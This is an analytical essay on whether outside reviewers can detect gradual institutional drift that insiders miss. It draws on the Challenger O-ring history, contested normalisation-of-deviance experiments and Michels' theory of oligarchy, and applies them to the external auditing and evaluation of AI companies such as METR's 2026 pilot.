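# Can outside reviewers detect institutional drift that insiders miss? Evidence, and the limits of outside bodies that oversee AI developers

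## Institutional drift, insiders and outside reviewers

Institutional drift is a gradual change in what an organisation does or accepts, away from its own stated standard, without anyone deciding on the overall change. A hospital ward, a bank or a space agency can end up far from its own rules through steps so small that none felt like a decision to the people who took them. A common remedy is to have outsiders examine the organisation. An outside body is any board, trust, panel, auditor, evaluator or regulator that examines an organisation without being part of its management. An outside reviewer is a person or team that carries out the examination for that body.

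In September 2026 six large AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. In early December the six (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to aim for a compliance review by an independent board committee by 31 January 2027, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already gone further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), where he committed his company to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's and cited the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent. It is far from clear that such reviewers would notice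 gradual drift that the companies' own staff miss. That depends largely on what is drifting and how independent the reviewers are.

### Two kinds of drift

An organisation drifts toward misconduct when it comes to accept acts that its rules, or the law, forbid. Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind normalisation of deviance* (2017) gives an everyday example. A driver looks at his phone when it bleeps, and nothing happens. After enough uneventful glances, he tells himself that the habit is safe and routinely checks messages while driving. If every driver in a delivery firm did the same and the dispatchers came to expect answers from the road, the firm would have drifted, even if its handbook still banned phones at the wheel.

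The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the Challenger launch, coined the term "normalisation of deviance" for the process by which people repeatedly judge a departure from a standard acceptable until it becomes the standard. In *Normalisation, Drift and Inversion*, Fox draws from Vaughan's study the point that this can happen without any formal decision to accept the deviance. An investigator trying to detect the drift may therefore find no memo recording it.

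Drift toward dominance happens when an organisation, or a few people in it, gathers power until others can no longer check it. Often each step is lawful. For example, a sports club's treasurer might offer to keep the membership list, then to draft the agenda for meetings, and later to hold the only bank card. The members thank her every time. Six years on, nobody can call a meeting, read the accounts or stand against her without her help, though the club never voted for that. Under company law and its codes, such dominance is a fault in itself. The UK Financial Reporting Council's *UK Corporate Governance Code 2024* (2024) calls for a board on which no individual or small group dominates decisions. But a reviewer who checked the treasurer's acts one by one against the club's rules would find no breach.

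Whether anyone notices either kind of drift depends on the baseline with which they compare present conduct. A fixed baseline stays at the original standard, while a moving baseline resets to recent practice. If a laboratory shortens its safety testing by a tenth every year, each cut is only a tenth relative to the previous year, but after seven years the testing is less than half its original length (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48).

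The main reason to measure drift from the organisation's own standard, and not from the point where harm begins, is that a written standard is visible, while nobody knows where that point is. *Rasmussen and practical drift*, a teaching page on industrial safety, notes that accidents are rare and that the boundary of safe operation is fuzzy and moves over time, so operators have little evidence of how close they are to it.

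Written procedure can also be a bad standard for judging drift. The safety researcher Sidney Dekker, whom *Rasmussen and practical drift* quotes, holds that as many departures from procedure may precede safe outcomes as precede accidents. Investigators who arrive after a crash easily find departures and, with hindsight, blame them. Erik Hollnagel, another safety researcher, goes further and calls the usual movement "a drift to success", in which people gradually learn to cope with conditions that the rule-writers never foresaw. *Rasmussen and practical drift* partly answers this objection by noting that drift to danger also includes changes in how people perceive risk and what they put first, which a count of broken procedures misses. Still, Dekker and Hollnagel are right that a gap between rule and practice proves little by itself. An outside reviewer therefore has to find the gap and then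 judge whether it matters, and judging it takes far more knowledge of the work than finding it.

### Open decisions, single violations and hidden plans

An organisation that openly changes course has not drifted, even if the change is unwelcome. The UK code, for example, lets companies depart from its provisions if they explain why. A chair should leave after nine years, but the board may extend the term for a limited time if it gives a clear explanation, which investors can then dispute. If the chair stays for a tenth and eleventh year without anyone raising the matter, the company has drifted. An open decision may well do more harm than drift, but it is not hard to detect.

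A single violation differs from drift in what happens afterwards. If colleagues treat the act as a breach, the standard has survived. But on the day, a single violation can look identical to the latest in a long series. In 2012 the captain of the cruise ship Costa Concordia left the standard course to pass close to an Italian island, in a "salute" to the people ashore, and 32 people died. Such salutes were commonplace, as *Rasmussen and practical drift* recounts, although this one, taken alone, would look like one captain's bad decision. A criminal suit alleged that the company's directors had promoted the salutes as marketing. Even the island's mayor, who did not work for the company, had got used to them. He had written to a captain of the line, giving thanks for the spectacle and calling it an "indispensable tradition".

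Deliberate incrementalism is the hardest case to tell from drift. A person or group decides on an end state, expects resistance, and makes the change in steps small enough that opponents may not notice. In drift, nobody plans the end state. The safety researcher Jens Rasmussen explained in 1997 how an organisation can move a long way without such a plan. It works within three limits: it goes bankrupt if it produces too little, its staff cannot cope if they have too much work, and it has an accident if it takes too much risk. Managers make sensible local adjustments to avoid bankruptcy, staff make them to avoid overwork, and both move the organisation closer to an accident.

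Rasmussen's model fits drift toward misconduct better than drift toward dominance. Nobody wants an accident, but somebody usually gains from extra power, so it is more reasonable to suspect a plan when an institution drifts toward dominance. Mixed cases, in which one ambitious person plans and a dozen colleagues drift along, are probably common too. An outside reviewer who compares the present with a fixed baseline will detect both planned and unplanned drift, though the two will look the same. Insiders who have drifted without a plan may be startled by the finding and even grateful for it, while those with a plan already know about the drift and have every reason to manage what the reviewer sees.

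### Degrees of being an outsider

People can be outsiders to an organisation to different degrees, depending on at least four factors: employment, money, personal ties and length of exposure. In corporate governance, the Financial Reporting Council has a similar list of circumstances likely to impair a director's independence. It includes employment by the company within the last five years, a material business relationship within the last three, share options or performance pay, close family ties with directors or senior staff, and more than nine years on the board. The board may still call such a director independent if it explains why, so the organisation under review makes the judgement.

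The international ethics code for accountants (IESBA, 2025) distinguishes independence of mind from independence in appearance. A reviewer has independence of mind when nothing compromises their judgement. They have independence in appearance when no circumstances would lead a reasonable and informed third party to doubt that judgement. Other people can inspect only the appearance, which is why the rules cover dates, fees and relatives.

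An evaluator can depend financially on AI companies to some degree even if it takes no cash from them. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems for dangerous capabilities and behaviour, has taken no funding from AI companies but uses significant free tokens, the units in which those companies sell the use of their models. Gyges (2026), a hostile critic, replies in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that tokens are the companies' main product and are worth millions of dollars. By contrast, Apollo Research, another evaluator, argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators should be paid fairly for their work, as in older industries.

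Personal ties are harder to measure and easier to leave out of disclosures. The National Law Review describes a director of a US public company who did not disclose his friendship with an executive. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, fined him $175,000 and barred him for five years from serving as a director or officer of such a company. METR has disclosed such ties unprompted, writing in a passage Gyges quotes that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees.

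Three imagined people show how the four lines come apart.

| | Employment | Money | Personal ties | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee in her first week | Inside | Inside: salary, perhaps shares | Almost none | Five days |
| Bank examiner, five years in the same bank | Outside: works for the supervisor | Outside | Probably many | Roughly 1,100 working days |
| Trustee who meets management four times a year | Outside | Depends on the fee and who sets it | Depends on who chose the trustee | Four meetings a year |

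Of the three, the new employee is by contract the most complete insider, yet she may be the best placed to notice something odd, because she has just read the handbook and remembers how her last employer did things. But she faces the difficulty Hollnagel raises, since she cannot yet tell a dangerous shortcut from a sensible adaptation. If she wants to keep her job, she also has good reason to assume that her colleagues know best.

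The examiner can tell the difference and knows which files to ask for. But after five years, the bank's recent practice may have become his own baseline, and he has spent a lot of time socializing with its staff. Five years is well within the UK code's nine-year limit, but that limit applies to directors, and calendar time is a poor measure of exposure. A director who attends ten meetings a year has ninety days of contact after nine years, while an examiner who comes in daily passes that in under five months.

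The trustee meets every three months, so more has changed by each meeting than an employee sees from one day to the next, which makes the change easier to notice. But management largely decides what goes into the meeting papers. A trustee who compares each quarter's papers with the last quarter's also has a moving baseline, though it moves quarterly rather than daily.

Some oversight arrangements deliberately combine insiders and outsiders. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) propose an audit team under a chief audit executive on the company's payroll, with some of the work contracted to outside firms. Staff auditors could see confidential information that the company would not share with outsiders.

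### Four kinds of outside body

A board or trust sits above management and can often appoint or remove the people who run the organisation. One example is Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) singles out as oversight from beyond the board of directors. An auditor or evaluator examines an organisation's claims, systems or conduct and reports on them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that third parties do this for AI developers, verifying their safety and security claims with deep access to non-public information. A regulator has legal powers, so the organisation cannot opt out of its scrutiny. A public watcher, such as a journalist, academic or newsletter writer, needs no permission and works from what the organisation publishes or its staff disclose.

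The terms "auditor" and "evaluator" imply different commitments. In an older statement, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR wrote that it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight.

### The case for outside review in five premises

The argument that outside review can catch and correct drift rests on five premises:

1. Insiders miss gradual change in their own organisation.
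2. Outside reviewers escape the causes of this.
3. Outside reviewers get to see the evidence.
4. They stay independent enough to judge the evidence and report what they find.
5. Someone acts on the report.

The case depends on all five premises, which the following sections test in turn. If each had an 80% chance of holding, independently of the others, the chance of all five holding would be only about a third. In practice, the premises are not independent. A reviewer who spends years inside an organization gains good access, but also makes friends there and comes to see its practices as normal.

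The claim that insiders miss gradual change is the least certain of the five, though many discussions take it for granted. Vaughan found that people at NASA had become so used to damage on the shuttle's booster seals that they no longer considered it deviant. Schneier (2016), in *IT Security and the Normalization of Deviance*, instead describes flagrant violations becoming normal despite what everyone involved knows. If Schneier's description fits an organisation better, its staff have little need for outsiders to spot problems. They need someone they can safely tell, so the best outside body would be one that listens well.

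Outsiders may also miss the problems that insiders miss. The mayor who praised the ship salutes had no job with the cruise line to protect, and an evaluator who trained alongside a company's engineers may see the same things as normal that they do.

Amodei has conceded that a company's own reports, however long, are selective: "We are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). Outside assessment can improve on this. In a pilot in early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw text of the models' reasoning, and to non-public information about how the companies used and monitored AI. But METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) notes that any company could have silently withdrawn before approving the use of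 its information, and that companies could redact what they had shared.

In the same report, METR acknowledges that its dependence on good working relationships with the companies affected its judgement calls, including how hard it pushed back on redactions. In some cases it held back an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. METR stands by its conclusions, and the report shows no sign that a major finding was left out. But drift tends to appear first in the kind of claim METR held back, which is minor, awkward and hard to prove.

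A reviewer can have one kind of authority to act without having the others. METR could publish the public report from its pilot without the companies' approval, but it could not require them to answer or stop anything. Gyges objects more sharply that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR would have inside the company.

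## Why insiders stop noticing gradual change

The belief that insiders miss gradual change in their own organisation comes mainly from the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 and a small set of laboratory experiments. The historical account has withstood scrutiny, but the most famous experiment has not. That matters because it was the one that tested people whose job was to catch other people's wrongdoing.

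### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between the segments of the shuttle's two booster rockets, keeping burning gas inside. The design allowed for no damage to the rings. On the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, hot gas eroded one ring by about a twentieth of an inch. By the time of the Challenger accident, engineers had tracked damage on 14 of the 24 earlier flights, according to *Rasmussen and practical drift*, and managers had approved waivers to keep the shuttle flying.

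Vaughan went through the records of those years for *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) and found a repeating cycle. Engineers at NASA, or at Morton Thiokol, the contractor that built the boosters, discovered damage after a flight and formally acknowledged that the joint was riskier than they had thought. They then measured the damage, ran tests and looked for a cause, and based on that work they declared the risk acceptable. When the shuttle flew again and another ring came back damaged, they compared the new damage with the damage they had already accepted, which had become their baseline.

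In early 1984, for instance, the engineers calculated the deepest cut the gas could make in a ring. They then tested a ring with a slightly deeper cut, just under a tenth of an inch, and found that it still sealed at about three times the pressure inside the booster. The test was sensible, but after it, any damage shallower than the tested cut counted as expected. In April 1985 a ring in one joint failed completely, and for the first time the gas ate into the backup ring behind it. The engineers found an explanation particular to that joint and improved the leak check that should have caught the fault. NASA placed a formal constraint on further launches, but a manager waived it for each flight that followed.

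In Vaughan's account, almost all of this followed the rules. People recorded the damage, discussed it at the required reviews and signed the required forms. Over four years, without any meeting deciding on the change, they stopped asking why the rings were being damaged at all and began asking whether the latest damage was within the known range.

Vaughan partly blames the form in which the evidence arrived. Some signals were mixed. A flight with damage would be followed by flights without any, so the damage looked like a passing fault. Other signals were weak, meaning ambiguous or seemingly unlikely to recur. After the coldest launch yet, in January 1985, engineers found the worst soot leakage they had seen and suspected the cold, but Florida had just had record low temperatures that nobody expected to see again soon. By the middle of 1985 the signals had become routine. Damage turned up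 on most flights, the engineers predicted it, and each new case seemed to confirm that they understood the joint.

NASA was also under schedule pressure because it had promised Congress a shuttle that would fly often and pay much of its own way. The shuttle flew nine times in 1985, and NASA planned 15 flights for 1986. In Vaughan's account, this pressure made trading off cost, schedule and safety an ordinary part of the job. She rejects the popular story that managers knowingly gambled with lives to keep to the timetable. An engineer needed hard numbers to argue for stopping the flights, but could argue for continuing them by pointing to the last successful one.

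Information was also lost through what she calls "structural secrecy", where the way an organisation is built keeps people from learning things that nobody is hiding. Before each launch, the boosters went through reviews at four levels, from the contractor up to NASA headquarters, and the presentation became shorter at each level. At the bottom, the engineers' doubts, test conditions and odd results took up pages. At the top, there might be one line recording that the damage was within past experience. Senior officials could read everything that reached them and still not know what the engineers knew. An outside reviewer who starts with the board's papers is reading the most condensed version.

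### Pressure, habit and newcomers

Challenger is one case, and NASA was an unusual organisation. Rasmussen's 1997 model is more general. In it, cost pressure and the wish for less effort push work toward an accident. The model suggests that people may fail to notice this movement partly because feedback about cost and effort arrives sooner than feedback about danger. Suppose two pharmacists in a hospital must check every prescription, but they skip the second check on busy nights. The queue shortens at once. The error that the second pharmacist would have caught may come up only once in several thousand prescriptions, and then on another ward, so within a week everyone in the pharmacy learns that skipping the check works.

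The former military engineer Scott Snook described how practice slowly moves away from written procedure as new habits are "legitimized through unremarkable repetition" (quoted in *Rasmussen and practical drift*). He was writing about a 1994 accident in which two American fighter jets shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. The pilots had misidentified the helicopters, but several units had also drifted into their own ways of working and communicated poorly with one another. The safety researcher Barry Turner called the long quiet stretch before such an accident its incubation period.

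In Rasmussen's model, regulators are part of the system that keeps work safe. Safety depends on a chain of control that runs from operators through managers and executives to regulators and legislators, and weak oversight is one of the conditions under which work drifts. The model is weak evidence that insiders stop noticing drift, though, since the pharmacists in the example may know that they are skipping a check.

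The management scholars Blake Ashforth and Vikas Anand address drift toward misconduct more directly in *The Normalization of Corruption in Organizations* (2003), describing three processes that reinforce one another. Corruption becomes institutionalised when a one-off act turns into a routine with its own budget line and paperwork. Members rationalise it by telling themselves that every competitor does the same, that nobody gets hurt or that they are doing it for the firm. They also socialise newcomers into it, often through small tasks that grow. A trainee in a sales office that bribes officials might book the restaurant in her first month, deliver an envelope of cash in her fourth and decide the size of the bribe in her second year, by which time defending the practice also means defending her own past conduct.

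Ashforth and Anand argue that members may eventually become unable to see that anything is improper. But people only make excuses for things they have noticed, so members must see the problem before they rationalise it, and some may never stop seeing it. The account also implies that a new employee's fresh perspective is temporary. She may notice that the restaurant bookings are strange, but within days a friendly colleague will have given her a reason to accept them.

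### The penny-jar experiments

Gino and Bazerman (2009) noted in *When misconduct goes unnoticed* that such accounts lacked empirical evidence, and set out to supply some. Participants saw a series of photographs of a jar of pennies, each with an estimate of the money in the jar, and either rejected the estimate or signed a statement that it was accurate to within 10%. The jar always held about $10. In the abrupt condition, the estimates were accurate for ten rounds and jumped to about $14 in the eleventh. In the gradual condition, they rose by about 40 cents a round and reached $14 in the same round. Both groups judged identical estimates for the last six rounds.

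The judges were paid like auditors who profit from pleasing a client. They earned 4% of every estimate they approved, but a computer checked one time in ten and fined them $5 if they had approved an estimate that was more than 10% off. Knowingly approving a $14 estimate therefore earned them 56 cents and cost an average of 50 cents in fines, for a net gain of only 6 cents. Later studies changed the pay to test whether money explained the result.

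| Study | People | How judges were paid | Approved inflated estimates after gradual rise | After abrupt jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76 | Share of approved estimates, risk of fine | 52% | 24% |
| 2 | 74 | Same | 43% | 12% |
| 3, with incentives | 73 | Same | 56% | 32% |
| 3, without incentives | 75 | Fixed fee | 31% | 16% |
| 4 | 65 | $1 for each correct judgement | 19% | 3% |

Judges approved less often when they were no longer paid for approving, so money clearly mattered. But the gap between gradual and abrupt change remained in every version, even when judges earned money only for being right.

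Gino and Bazerman argued that at least part of this happened without awareness. In study 3, judges in the gradual condition took 5.6 seconds on average to decide, compared with 7.4 for the others. Afterwards they completed word stems such as "F R _ _ _", which can become "fraud" or "fresh", and produced fewer words related to wrongdoing. In study 2, participants made their own estimates after twelve rounds of judging. Those who had watched the gradual rise guessed $11.14 on average, and the others guessed $10.23.

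The judges' guesses support a more modest conclusion than the paper's title suggests. In the gradual condition, their guesses had moved a little over a quarter of the way from the true amount to the false figure of $14. Many of these judges must have approved estimates they only half believed. Nobody told them the true amounts during the rounds, so they could reasonably treat a long run of estimates as information about the pennies. In this experiment, moral numbness would be hard to tell apart from ordinary learning from bad data.

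Repetition also increased approval, even without a gradual build-up. In study 1, 3% of the abrupt group approved the first $14 estimate, and 37% approved one five rounds later.

### What happened to the evidence

All of this depends on data that nobody can now check. The website Many Co-Authors collects statements from Francesca Gino's co-authors about who handled the data in their joint papers. In its entry on *When Misconduct Goes Unnoticed*, Max Bazerman says that Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four studies, that he never had access to the raw data, and that he does not have the data needed to reproduce the results. In February 2025 he added that he had joined a direct replication of one representative study. The replication did not confirm the original result, and he no longer stands by the paper's claims.

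Bazerman does not identify the study or give the size of the effect in his message. A single failed replication can be bad luck, but he had every reason to hope for a success. FORRT's *Nameless+harmless=blameless*, an entry in a register of replications, lists another failure, a 2025 attempt to repeat one study from a related paper by the two of them and a third author. In the 2009 paper, the statistical test for study 2 counts 200 judgements, although 74 people judging two rounds make 148. That may well be a simple slip.

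Harvard's case against Gino concerns other papers, which date from 2012, 2014, 2015 and 2020, according to Chavez and Devine Guzmán (2026) in *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling*. An internal investigation found that her research on why people lie and cheat rested on falsified data, as Carapezza (2025) reported in *In extremely rare move, Harvard revokes tenure*. Harvard put her on leave in 2023 and revoked her tenure in 2025. Gino sued, and she denies misconduct, as Flaherty (2026) notes in *Judge Sides With Harvard in Gino's Tenure Case*. Data Colada, the research blog that raised the early allegations, wrote that it believed many more of her papers contain fake data, "Perhaps dozens", as quoted in *A new generation of poster children of fraud in behavioral science* (2023). That is a suspicion about her work in general and doesn't establish whether the penny-jar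 data are fake.

The courts have not settled the dispute over the data either. On 2 November 2026 a federal judge ruled for Harvard on all eight of Gino's claims, but he emphasised that he was not determining whether she had committed research misconduct (Chavez, 2026, *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino's Claims, Averting Trial*). Later that month Gino asked him to reconsider one claim, for breach of contract. He has not entered a final judgment, and Harvard's counterclaim for defamation is still pending.

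The 2009 paper is best treated as a clever design without a usable result, because there is no data, a replication failed, and a co-author has withdrawn his support.

### What the other experiments show

In 2015, David Welsh and three colleagues, none of them Gino, published an experiment on people's own cheating rather than their tolerance for cheating by others. In the version described in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect*, 73 students solved maths problems in three rounds, marked their own answers and paid themselves from an envelope. Hidden codes let the researchers later match each worksheet to its answer sheet and see who had cheated. For one group, the payment per correct answer rose from $0.25 to $1.00 to $2.50. A second group earned nothing in the first two rounds and $2.50 in the third, and a third group earned $2.50 throughout.

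*How Unethical Behavior Becomes Habit* (Gino, Ordóñez and Welsh, 2014) reports that in the last round, about 60% of the students whose pay rose gradually cheated, against about 30% of those whose pay jumped suddenly to $2.50. Students on constant pay also cheated at about half the gradual group's rate. They had just as many chances to cheat, and for more money, so repeated temptation alone does not explain the difference, and starting small seems to have mattered. Gino co-wrote this popular article but not the study itself. The article also recommends having customers sign an honesty statement at the top of a form, based on a 2012 paper that has since been retracted.

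The groups were small, however. If the researchers divided the 73 students about equally, the main result comes to roughly 14 students cheating in one group and 7 in the other. The paper also includes three more studies, and the team used three different tasks across the four, as UNC Kenan-Flagler's *Caution* explains. The researchers propose that people justify a small act by telling themselves that no one got hurt, and the next, slightly worse act then feels fine. Putting participants in a vigilant frame of mind reduced the effect.

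That mechanism fits Ashforth and Anand's rationalising far better than it fits a failure to notice. Someone who takes a quarter for a problem she didn't solve, and tells herself it's only a quarter, has noticed what she is doing. If drift in organisations mostly works this way, Schneier's description of people who know about the violations is more accurate than Vaughan's, and a reviewer could learn a good deal by asking staff in confidence what they have been making excuses for.

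Bribery seems to show the opposite pattern. In *The Road to Bribery and Corruption* (2017), Köbis, van Prooijen and colleagues ran four experiments and found that severe corruption was more likely when people got the chance all at once than when they had started with something minor. In the first, 86 students each played the head of a construction company bidding for contracts worth $120,000. Some could invite the official in charge on a private holiday, which secured them an advantage in all later rounds. Others could start with a banquet, which bought a smaller advantage, and move up to the holiday later. The total cost was the same, as PsyPost's *When 'golden opportunity' to bribe arises, it's hard to pass up* (2017) describes, but the students bribed much more readily when they could go straight to the holiday. The pattern held with real money and when real people played all the roles.

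*Leaping into Corruption*, a Scientific American article by two of the researchers, suggests that people may find it easier to keep a good opinion of themselves after a single unethical act than after a series of them. The participants understood what they were doing, since they rated severe bribery as less moral than mild bribery or none. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether people notice gradual change. But they do show that some of the worst misconduct involves no drift, so a reviewer who looks only for slow trends would miss it.

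The conflict between Welsh and Köbis may be smaller than it looks. Bribery is easier to recognize as misconduct than rounding up one's score. The bribery game also lasted only five rounds, and Köbis thought that people might be especially reluctant to bribe repeatedly when the decisions come in quick succession. In a real office, months can pass between decisions, and colleagues supply excuses.

More recent work suggests that escalation depends a good deal on circumstances. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Less Unethical Behavior Happen?*, gave people 20 rounds in which they could deceive. Deception escalated under one pay scheme. Under another, in which pay accumulated, it escalated only among participants who were dissatisfied with their pay. Reeck and Ariely (2025), in *Dishonest behavior can transition to continuous ethical transgressions*, report six experiments in which repeated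 dishonest acts could turn into continuous dishonesty. Ariely co-wrote the retracted 2012 paper with Gino and Bazerman, so it would be good for another team to replicate this result before readers rely on it.

Without the 2009 paper, fair evidence remains that people's own conduct can get worse in small steps, at least under some conditions, but no dependable experiment shows that people fail to notice gradual misconduct in others. That stronger claim now rests mainly on Vaughan's history and on Gino and Bazerman's analogy with eyesight. The psychologist Daniel Simons and others have shown that people often miss gradual changes in a picture in front of them.

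### The judges were reviewers

The penny-jar study's design is still relevant to outside review. The judges did not work for whoever produced the estimates, so they had no colleagues to protect and no years of habit. In study 4 they earned money only by being right. If the result had been sound, it would have meant that people miss a change because they watch it step by step, whether or not they work at the organisation, and that outside reviewers could therefore miss it too.

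Gino and Bazerman open with the example of an outsider, an accountant who audits a large corporation for four years. In one version, the accounts are clean for three years and break the law in places in the fourth. In the other, the corporation stretches the law a little further each year and arrives at the same fourth-year accounts. They expected the accountant to be much less likely to refuse to sign in the second version. That prediction now lacks a good test, but it is plausible. Vaughan's account of mixed, weak and routine signals doesn't depend on who pays the observer, and an auditor who had read every flight report since 1981 would have received the same signals in the same order as the insiders did.

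The experiment also did not include anyone who joined in round 11, the kind of newcomer who matters most to the case for outside review. The judges in the abrupt condition did well because they had first seen ten honest estimates, which gave them an accurate baseline to compare with the jump. A newcomer would have had only a picture of some pennies and the figure of $14, and might have approved it. A new reviewer has not got used to the change, but she still needs some record of what things were like before it.

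### Insiders who noticed

On the evening before the Challenger launch, Thiokol's engineers argued against it because the O-rings were forecast to be at around 30°F. The coldest previous launch, in January 1985, had been at 53°F and had leaked a lot of soot, so the engineers recommended not launching below that temperature. NASA's managers challenged their evidence during a long teleconference. Thiokol's managers asked for a break to confer, then approved the launch over their engineers' objections, and all seven crew members died.

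The engineers who objected to launching Challenger the evening before were alarmed by a sudden change, a forecast more than 20 degrees colder than anything in their experience, so their objection doesn't show that insiders notice gradual change. The limit they proposed was a product of drift. They chose 53°F because it was the coldest temperature at which the shuttle had flown, although that flight had come back with damaged seals. An engineer who still held to the original design would have had grounds to object to launching in any weather. Evidence the engineers had previously accepted also weakened their case. Soot had leaked past an O-ring on a flight at 75°F, so NASA's managers could reply that the link with cold was unproven.

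Some warnings came six months before the Challenger accident, so a sudden cold snap cannot explain them. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, wrote to his company's vice-president for engineering that the seal problem could cost lives. In the same month Richard Cook, a budget analyst in his first weeks at NASA headquarters, told his superiors what worried engineers there had said to him about the seals. Both men had seen that the problem as a whole was getting worse, and said so in writing. Being a newcomer may have contributed to Cook's warning, although he learned of the danger from people who had been there for years.

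Insiders in less dramatic workplaces can also often describe the drift around them. *The Corruption of Project Governance Through Normalization of Deviance* (2024) analyses 52 project professionals' accounts of their organisations coming to treat deviant behaviour as normal, including what they thought had caused it and how it turned out. The sample cannot show how often insiders notice drift, because people who never noticed it would have had nothing to report. Some may have recognised the pattern only after a project failed. But the accounts do rule out the strongest form of the premise, that insiders cannot see drift at all.

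Insiders tend to lose sight of gradual change when each step is small and comes with a respectable reason, and when nothing bad follows. Some notice anyway, but they may be unable to prove it, or the people who could act on it may have heard only a one-line summary. Nobody has measured how often each of these happens in ordinary organisations.

### Whether drift is visible only in hindsight

After the accident, the presidential commission that investigated it compared the damage with the temperature on every earlier flight. For the type of joint that failed, all four flights with rings at 63°F or colder had shown damage, against three of the twenty at 66°F or warmer. The discussion the night before the launch had centred on the flights with damage, and among those alone the pattern is hard to see. Someone could have made the fuller comparison without secret information, by looking at all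 the flights together, including those without damage, instead of treating each as a separate case.

A competent outsider would not necessarily have spotted the danger. The commission knew that a seal had failed and that the day had been cold, but a reviewer in 1985 would have had to pick out this joint from thousands of parts and temperature from dozens of variables. Dekker's warning about hindsight applies here, and it applies to Vaughan's method too, because she chose her case for its disastrous outcome. Engineers deal with unexpected behaviour in most machines by finding an anomaly, testing it, setting a tolerance and carrying on, and they are usually right to. Columbia, lost in 2003 after NASA had grown used to foam breaking off the fuel tank, shows that Challenger was not an isolated case, but it too entered the literature because people died.

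The objection is much stronger against predicting accidents than against detecting drift. Before the first flight, NASA had a written requirement that the rings suffer no damage. By 1984, anybody could have compared it with the flight reports and seen that NASA was no longer applying it, without knowing what would happen later. A reviewer who made this comparison would also have found other parts that NASA had accepted outside their original specifications and that never caused any harm, and would have had to argue about each one with engineers who knew the hardware far better.

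## Drift toward dominance

Few organisations have a written limit on how much power their leaders may gather, so a reviewer looking for drift toward dominance often lacks a standard as definite as NASA's rule on O-ring damage.

Reviewers may also have no complaint to follow up, because each duty the club treasurer takes on saves the members a tedious job. She gets better at running the club while everyone else gets out of practice, so each year the members can honestly make a stronger case for leaving her in charge.

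### Michels and the printers' union

The sociologist Robert Michels turned this kind of story into a general theory in *Political Parties* (1911). He studied Europe's socialist parties, especially the German Social Democrats, because they were committed to equality. If a few leaders came to rule even there, he thought, they would do so anywhere. His "iron law of oligarchy" rests on roughly four premises:

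1. A large organisation cannot decide everything in mass meetings, so its members must delegate.
2. Full-time officials acquire skills and information that ordinary members lack, and they control the funds and the party press.
3. Most members have little time for running the organisation and are grateful to those who do it.
4. Officials come to depend on their posts for income and standing, and use their advantages to keep them.

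Michels concluded, "Who says organization, says oligarchy." His first two premises are hard to deny for an organisation with thousands of members, but they show only that leaders start with an advantage. Permanent rule follows only if members also stay passive and leaders have too much to lose by giving up power.

*Union Democracy* (Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman, 1956) describes how two parties competed for decades for the offices of the International Typographical Union, which represented printers in North America, and how members regularly voted incumbents out. Printers worked odd hours and spent much of their free time with one another, so they could discuss union politics without relying on the leadership for information. They also earned good wages in a respected trade, so a defeated officer could return to the print shop without losing much pay or status.

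One such union is enough to refute an iron law, although Lipset and his co-authors considered it an exception that depended on unusual conditions. The union's example also suggests a remedy other than outside review. The party out of office knew the union from the inside and could win votes by pointing out what the leaders were doing. Most companies have no such opposition party, since an employee who campaigns to replace the chief executive will probably lose her job.

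### What power does to the people who hold it

Michels thought that office also changes the character of those who hold it. The psychologist David Kipnis tested a version of this idea in 1972 by having 28 students each manage four workers in a simulated business. Some could raise or cut pay and transfer or fire workers, while the others had only their title and persuasion. The workers did not exist, and Kipnis gave every manager the same reports of their output. The managers with more power tried to influence the workers more often, thought less of their work and wanted less to do with them socially. They were also more likely to believe that the workers had performed because of the manager's power and not because they wanted to do well. A leader who believes this can sincerely conclude that the organisation needs more of her control.

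Adam Galinsky and three colleagues reported in 2006 that power makes people worse at seeing things from another person's position. In one experiment, 57 students wrote about a time when they had power over someone or a time when someone had power over them, then drew a letter E on their own foreheads. Among those who recalled having power, 33% drew the E so that it read correctly from their own side and backwards to anyone facing them, compared with 12% of the others. That gap amounts to only a handful of students. In 2016, the Many Labs 3 project, which repeated ten psychological findings with more than 3,000 participants, included one of the experiments from Galinsky's paper and found practically no effect.

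Kipnis's result has more support. In 1998 John Georgesen and Monica Harris pooled experiments on power and evaluation, and found that people with more power tend to rate others lower and themselves higher. Many of those experiments were small and old, and supervising imaginary workers for an hour is very different from managing real ones for ten years. It is reasonable to expect leaders to judge themselves too kindly, but we can't tell from laboratory evidence how much this adds to drift.

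### Why citizens put up with small steps

Political scientists have studied gradual power-gathering most closely in elected governments, where they call it democratic backsliding. In *Democracy and Its Vulnerabilities*, Luo and Przeworski (2019) ask how small steps can add up to a catastrophe while the people who will suffer from it fail to react in time. Their model offers an explanation other than the obvious one, that nobody notices such small steps.

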